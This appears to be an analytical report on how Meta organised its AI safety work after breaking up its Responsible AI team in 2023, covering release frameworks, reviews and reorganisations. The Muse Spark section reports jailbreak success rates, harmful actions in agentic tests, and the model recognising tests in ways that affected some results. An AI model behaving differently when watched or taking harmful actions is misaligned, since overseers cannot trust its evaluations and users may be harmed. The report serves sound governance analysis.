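Published evaluations would let outsiders check the products themselves. A useful report on a sticker generator would give results by nationality and include the prompts and the number of images. Outside tests can supplement the company's own, but they provide little evidence about how it organises its staff. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* found that women made up 32% of Emu's pictures of "a scientist", compared with 0% and 4% for two other models and 76% for OpenAI's DALL-E. Emu did better than the two lowest models, but the test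 cannot show whether a central team, an embedded specialist or a better dataset made the difference. It also does not establish what the right percentage would be.

The best evidence would be a record of problems caught before release, but it is also the hardest to get. The public sees the faults that reach users, but it learned of the Bing memo only because a journalist reported on it. A company could publish how many serious faults its staff found before launch, how many it fixed, and how many it knowingly released. Meta told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that it was releasing AI features in stages so that it could address concerns before giving more people access. With staged releases, the company could compare the faults staff found before anyone had the feature with those early users reported, and the share found by staff should grow if embedding works.

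## Meta's AI safety work after the breakup

### What already existed in autumn 2023

Meta was already testing and safeguarding its generative AI products before the RAI staff moved. *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, which Meta published in September 2023, explains how the company prepared the chatbots and image tools it was about to launch. People labelled the model's answers as safe or unsafe according to Meta's policies. Meta used the labels to train a reward model, which scores answers for safety, and then trained the chatbot to give answers that scored well. It used a separate reward model for helpfulness because a single model did not balance the two well. Automated filters checked what users typed and what the chatbot replied, and could substitute a pre-written response.

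Red teams, including "specialized teams with expertise in responsible and safe AI", spent thousands of additional hours trying to provoke bad answers from the chatbots. Meta did not name the specialized teams, so some Responsible AI staff may have been doing this work before they formally moved.

Meta (2023) described similar testing of its Llama 2 language model in an October statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit. More than 2,500 people had probed Llama 2 and other companies' models at the DEF CON hacking convention that August. Meta also wrote in the statement that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team". Less than a month later, The Information reported that Meta had broken up the team.

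A safeguard that Meta announced after November 2023 is weak evidence that embedding worked unless it went beyond what the company was already doing and the transferred staff contributed to it. For example, in December 2023 Meta released Purple Llama, a set of open safety tools that included CyberSecEval, which tests whether a language model poses cybersecurity risks. The tools came out within weeks of the transfer, so work on them was probably well under way before it, and cybersecurity was not the RAI team's speciality.

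### Rules for releasing frontier models

In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, rules for deciding whether its most advanced models were safe to release. According to Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the framework fulfilled a commitment from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. That promise to governments is a better explanation for the framework than the 2023 transfer.

The framework starts from disasters that a model might help someone cause with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. For each one, experts describe threat scenarios, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network. Meta (2025) then sorted models into three levels:

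- **Moderate:** the model gives an attacker no significant help with any scenario, and Meta can release it.
- **High:** the model gives significant help, and Meta keeps it inside the company until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" an attacker to carry out a scenario, and no safeguard fixes this. Meta stops developing it.

Meta acknowledged that testing could not yet put a definitive number on "significant help", so senior staff made the final assessment using their judgement. In the framework, Meta gave the release decision to "a leadership team" without saying who was on it. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the commitment "very high-level" and described the bar for cyber risks as very high. The vagueness about who decides is just as serious, because how strictly a rule based on judgement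 is applied depends on who applies it.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced these rules in April 2026. It added a third kind of risk, people losing control of an AI system, and lowered the threshold from models that "uniquely enable" a scenario to those that "substantially contribute" to one. It also specified who makes decisions. A Director of Alignment and Risk runs the assessments and works under the Chief AI Officer, who must approve any release. Either can ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

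This is launch authority, which the RAI team seems never to have had. The reporting line weakens that authority, because the Chief AI Officer can presumably overrule a Director who wants to hold a model back. Meta is also developing a way for employees to confidentially report breaches of the framework. Reports will go to the same two people and to an internal governance group that periodically reviews how Meta manages risk. The governance group and the board, which oversees compliance, come closest to the outside layer that Kompella recommended, but the framework's account of release decisions mentions neither.

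### The Muse safety reports

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes how the process worked for the first of the company's Muse models. Before Meta added safeguards, testers could not rule out that Muse Spark would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so they rated it high risk. Meta then trained and filtered it to refuse dangerous requests, and added monitoring for users who kept trying. The finished system refused 98% of the requests in one biology test and more than 99% in a test on chemical agents. Legal, policy, risk and compliance staff took part in the review, and the Chief AI Officer and the Director lowered the rating to "moderate or lower". Meta released the model in its Meta AI assistant.

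Meta included results in which Muse Spark did worse than its rivals. When an automated attacker adapted its prompts during a conversation, it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of whether models acting as agents would take harmful actions, Muse Spark did so 47.7% of the time and the other two never did. Meta considered the agent result "not yet relevant" because the Meta AI assistant could not yet act on a user's behalf in that way.

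Apollo Research, an outside safety group, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model the group had examined. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safer than it is. Meta's follow-up found that this recognition had some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, but none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or determined whether the model launched.

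Meta's next products made the agent results more pressing. By September 2026 the company had an agent, Muse, and in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) set out to explain how far users could trust it. Sheasha is a software engineer and a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, which developed the Muse models. In October Meta released a more capable model, Muse Wonder, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as working through obstacles but checking with the user before important actions.

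The Muse Spark report credits two groups, the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and an AI Security Team. The same two teams wrote Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) in July, so the arrangement lasted at least from one release to the next. By 2026, Meta again had dedicated safety teams, this time inside the organisation that builds the models. A specialist there can have a safety manager instead of a product manager. The sparse announcements of 2023 left open which kind of manager specialists would have.

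It is much harder to trace these teams back to the RAI team. The reports credit teams and give one contact name each, so they don't show whether any former RAI members took part. The subject has also changed. The RAI team was best known for measuring whether systems treated groups of people fairly, but the Muse Spark report's contents list has no section on whether the model works equally well for men and women or different ethnic groups, although it has one on cultural alignment. For everyday content safety, Meta said it had met its internal standards but gave no figures.

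### The chatbot rules

In August 2025, Reuters published *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*. Its reporter, Jeff Horwitz, had reviewed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. The rules let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

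The document ran to more than 200 pages. Salon (2025) reported that it allowed a chatbot to tell an eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that the rules did forbid describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay. Whoever wrote the rules had considered the risk to children but still allowed too much.

Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fudzilla's *Meta’s AI rules allowed bots to flirt with kids* (2025). Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It told Reuters that the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that it had removed them. According to PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted sensual chats with kids*, Meta did not comment on the passage about race. It later added rules for teenagers'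 use of its chatbots.

Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* accused the company of leaving the rules unchanged until Reuters made them public. Horwitz's account is slightly more favorable to Meta, which removed the passages after he asked about them but before he published. In both accounts, Meta made the change after a journalist's questions, although several of its own departments had already read and approved the text.

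A rule like this can undermine the safeguards that depend on it. If Meta still trained its chatbots as it had described in 2023, people checked answers against company policy to label them safe or unsafe. A labeller who followed these standards would have marked a flirtatious reply to a child as acceptable, and the reward model would have learned to score it as safe. Red teams would also have missed such replies if they counted only breaches of policy. In 2026, Meta similarly used its content policy to decide what counted as a successful attack on Muse Spark.

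Under the RAI team's own fairness scheme, this was a failure at the policy level, where the team could advise but others wrote the rules. Keeping the team together would not by itself have changed who approved the standards. An independent group might have objected more strongly, but the chief ethicist's approval shows that specialists can also get things wrong. The reporting does not show whether former RAI staff wrote, reviewed or opposed the rules. The link to the 2023 decision is therefore circumstantial. The failure arose 21 months after the breakup became public, in the area of work that most of the team had joined.

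### Automated risk review

For years, human reviewers had checked new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for misinformation and for risks to privacy and children. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) cites internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its work and get an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch (TipRanks, *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments, NPR reports*).

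Under the old system, NPR reported, an update could not reach billions of users until the reviewers approved it. Under the new one, people would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team would decide which ones. NPR quoted the objection that "most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts".

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. That would be sensible, since an expert's time is better spent on a chatbot for teenagers than on a new button colour. But the documents included sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

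Much depends on how well the system sorts the projects. Suppose 50 of the projects Meta reviews carry a serious risk, and the questionnaire flags 80% of them for a human (these figures are invented). The other 10 would launch without expert review. The system relies on answers from the product teams, who may not recognise a risk they have never been trained to look for.

heise online's *Internal documents* reported an exception for the European Union, where the legal requirements are stricter. Fairness testing at Meta had followed the same pattern, optional except where the housing settlement required it.

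Like the 2023 breakup, this change gave product organisations more responsibility for safety. But the reviews were separate from the RAI team's work, and Meta could have automated them with the team still in place. The 2025 change is also a clearer example of product teams gaining power over launches, because it took launch authority away from reviewers, whereas the specialists Meta moved in 2023 had little or none.

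### Reorganisations since 2023

In May 2025, eighteen months after the breakup, Meta split its generative AI work between two teams. One, led by Connor Hayes, was responsible for the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The other, AGI Foundations, led by Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel, was responsible for the Llama models and related technology. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* quoted a memo in which Chris Cox, the chief product officer, hoped to give each group "more ownership while minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies". Meta cut no jobs in the change.

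The split made embedded safety work harder, because a specialist often needs to test both a model and the product built on it, as with WhatsApp's stickers. After May 2025 the language models and the assistant that used them had different managers. A specialist who followed a fault from one to the other would create the kind of dependency that Cox wanted to minimise.

Later that year Meta moved its frontier AI work again, into Meta Superintelligence Labs. The company dates its "ground-up overhaul" of AI to fourteen months before Muse Wonder's release, or about August 2025. The upheaval continued into 2026. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) described open discontent in the 6,500-person unit, where Meta had drafted elite engineers to label data. Meta's chief technology officer called that reorganisation "atrocious".

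It is unclear whether the embedded roles of 2023 survived these changes. Axios' account of the May 2025 split doesn't mention safety staff, and the Muse reports don't describe the careers of the people who wrote them. Staff lists or accounts from former RAI members could settle the question. Either way, the managers who received the RAI staff in 2023 were working in a very different organisation two years later, so it is hard to credit the transfer with the Muse safety reports or blame it for later failures.

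### The Virtue AI hires

In June 2026 Meta Superintelligence Labs hired the three founders of Virtue AI, an AI security startup, and other members of its staff. The founders were Bo Li, Sanmi Koyejo and Dawn Song, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Meta hired the group to stress-test and improve its safety protocols, according to *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta said at the time that its systems had to stay stable and reliable as it served billions of users and built more advanced agents, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*).

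On October 2, just over three months after news of the hiring, Meta confirmed that it was letting the Virtue AI staff go. Its spokesperson Andy Stone told Gold (2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*) that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" and blamed clashing work styles. He said that Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk.

"Work styles" could refer to a disagreement over how long to test a model before launch, or to an ordinary clash between a small startup and a very large company. Stone's assurance about the lab's continued focus has some support, because its existing safety teams had published the Muse Spark report before the newcomers arrived. Still, within weeks of launching an agent, Meta lost people it had recruited specifically to strengthen its safety work.

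One sign that embedding is working is that specialists are still doing safety work a year later, and this group left in less than four months. But its members came from outside Meta almost three years after the RAI team's breakup and joined an organisation that did not exist in 2023. Their departure is some evidence of how well Meta kept safety specialists in 2026, but it is very little evidence of what happened to the RAI staff.

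### The White House commitments

Meta has since promised the US government that it will have an internal safety team. On December 3, 2026, the Trump administration's AI task force met with Meta, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which had all signed a White House accord on AI in September. Each company has until December 31 to set up an internal team to oversee its models' safety and to bring in an outside auditor, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

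By the same date, they are to announce a plan for technical controls that monitor their models and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The commitments are voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out on December 6 that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Meta could probably meet the first commitment with its existing safety teams. The auditor and the board committee could add more, because neither would report to the Chief AI Officer. An auditor could take a problem to directors who have no launch date to meet, but the published terms do not let the auditor or the committee stop a release.

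Meta's promise of an internal team is weak evidence that it has reversed the 2023 decision. Five other companies made the same promise on the same day, and the promise concerns models that break into computer systems, not the fairness and transparency work that the RAI team did.
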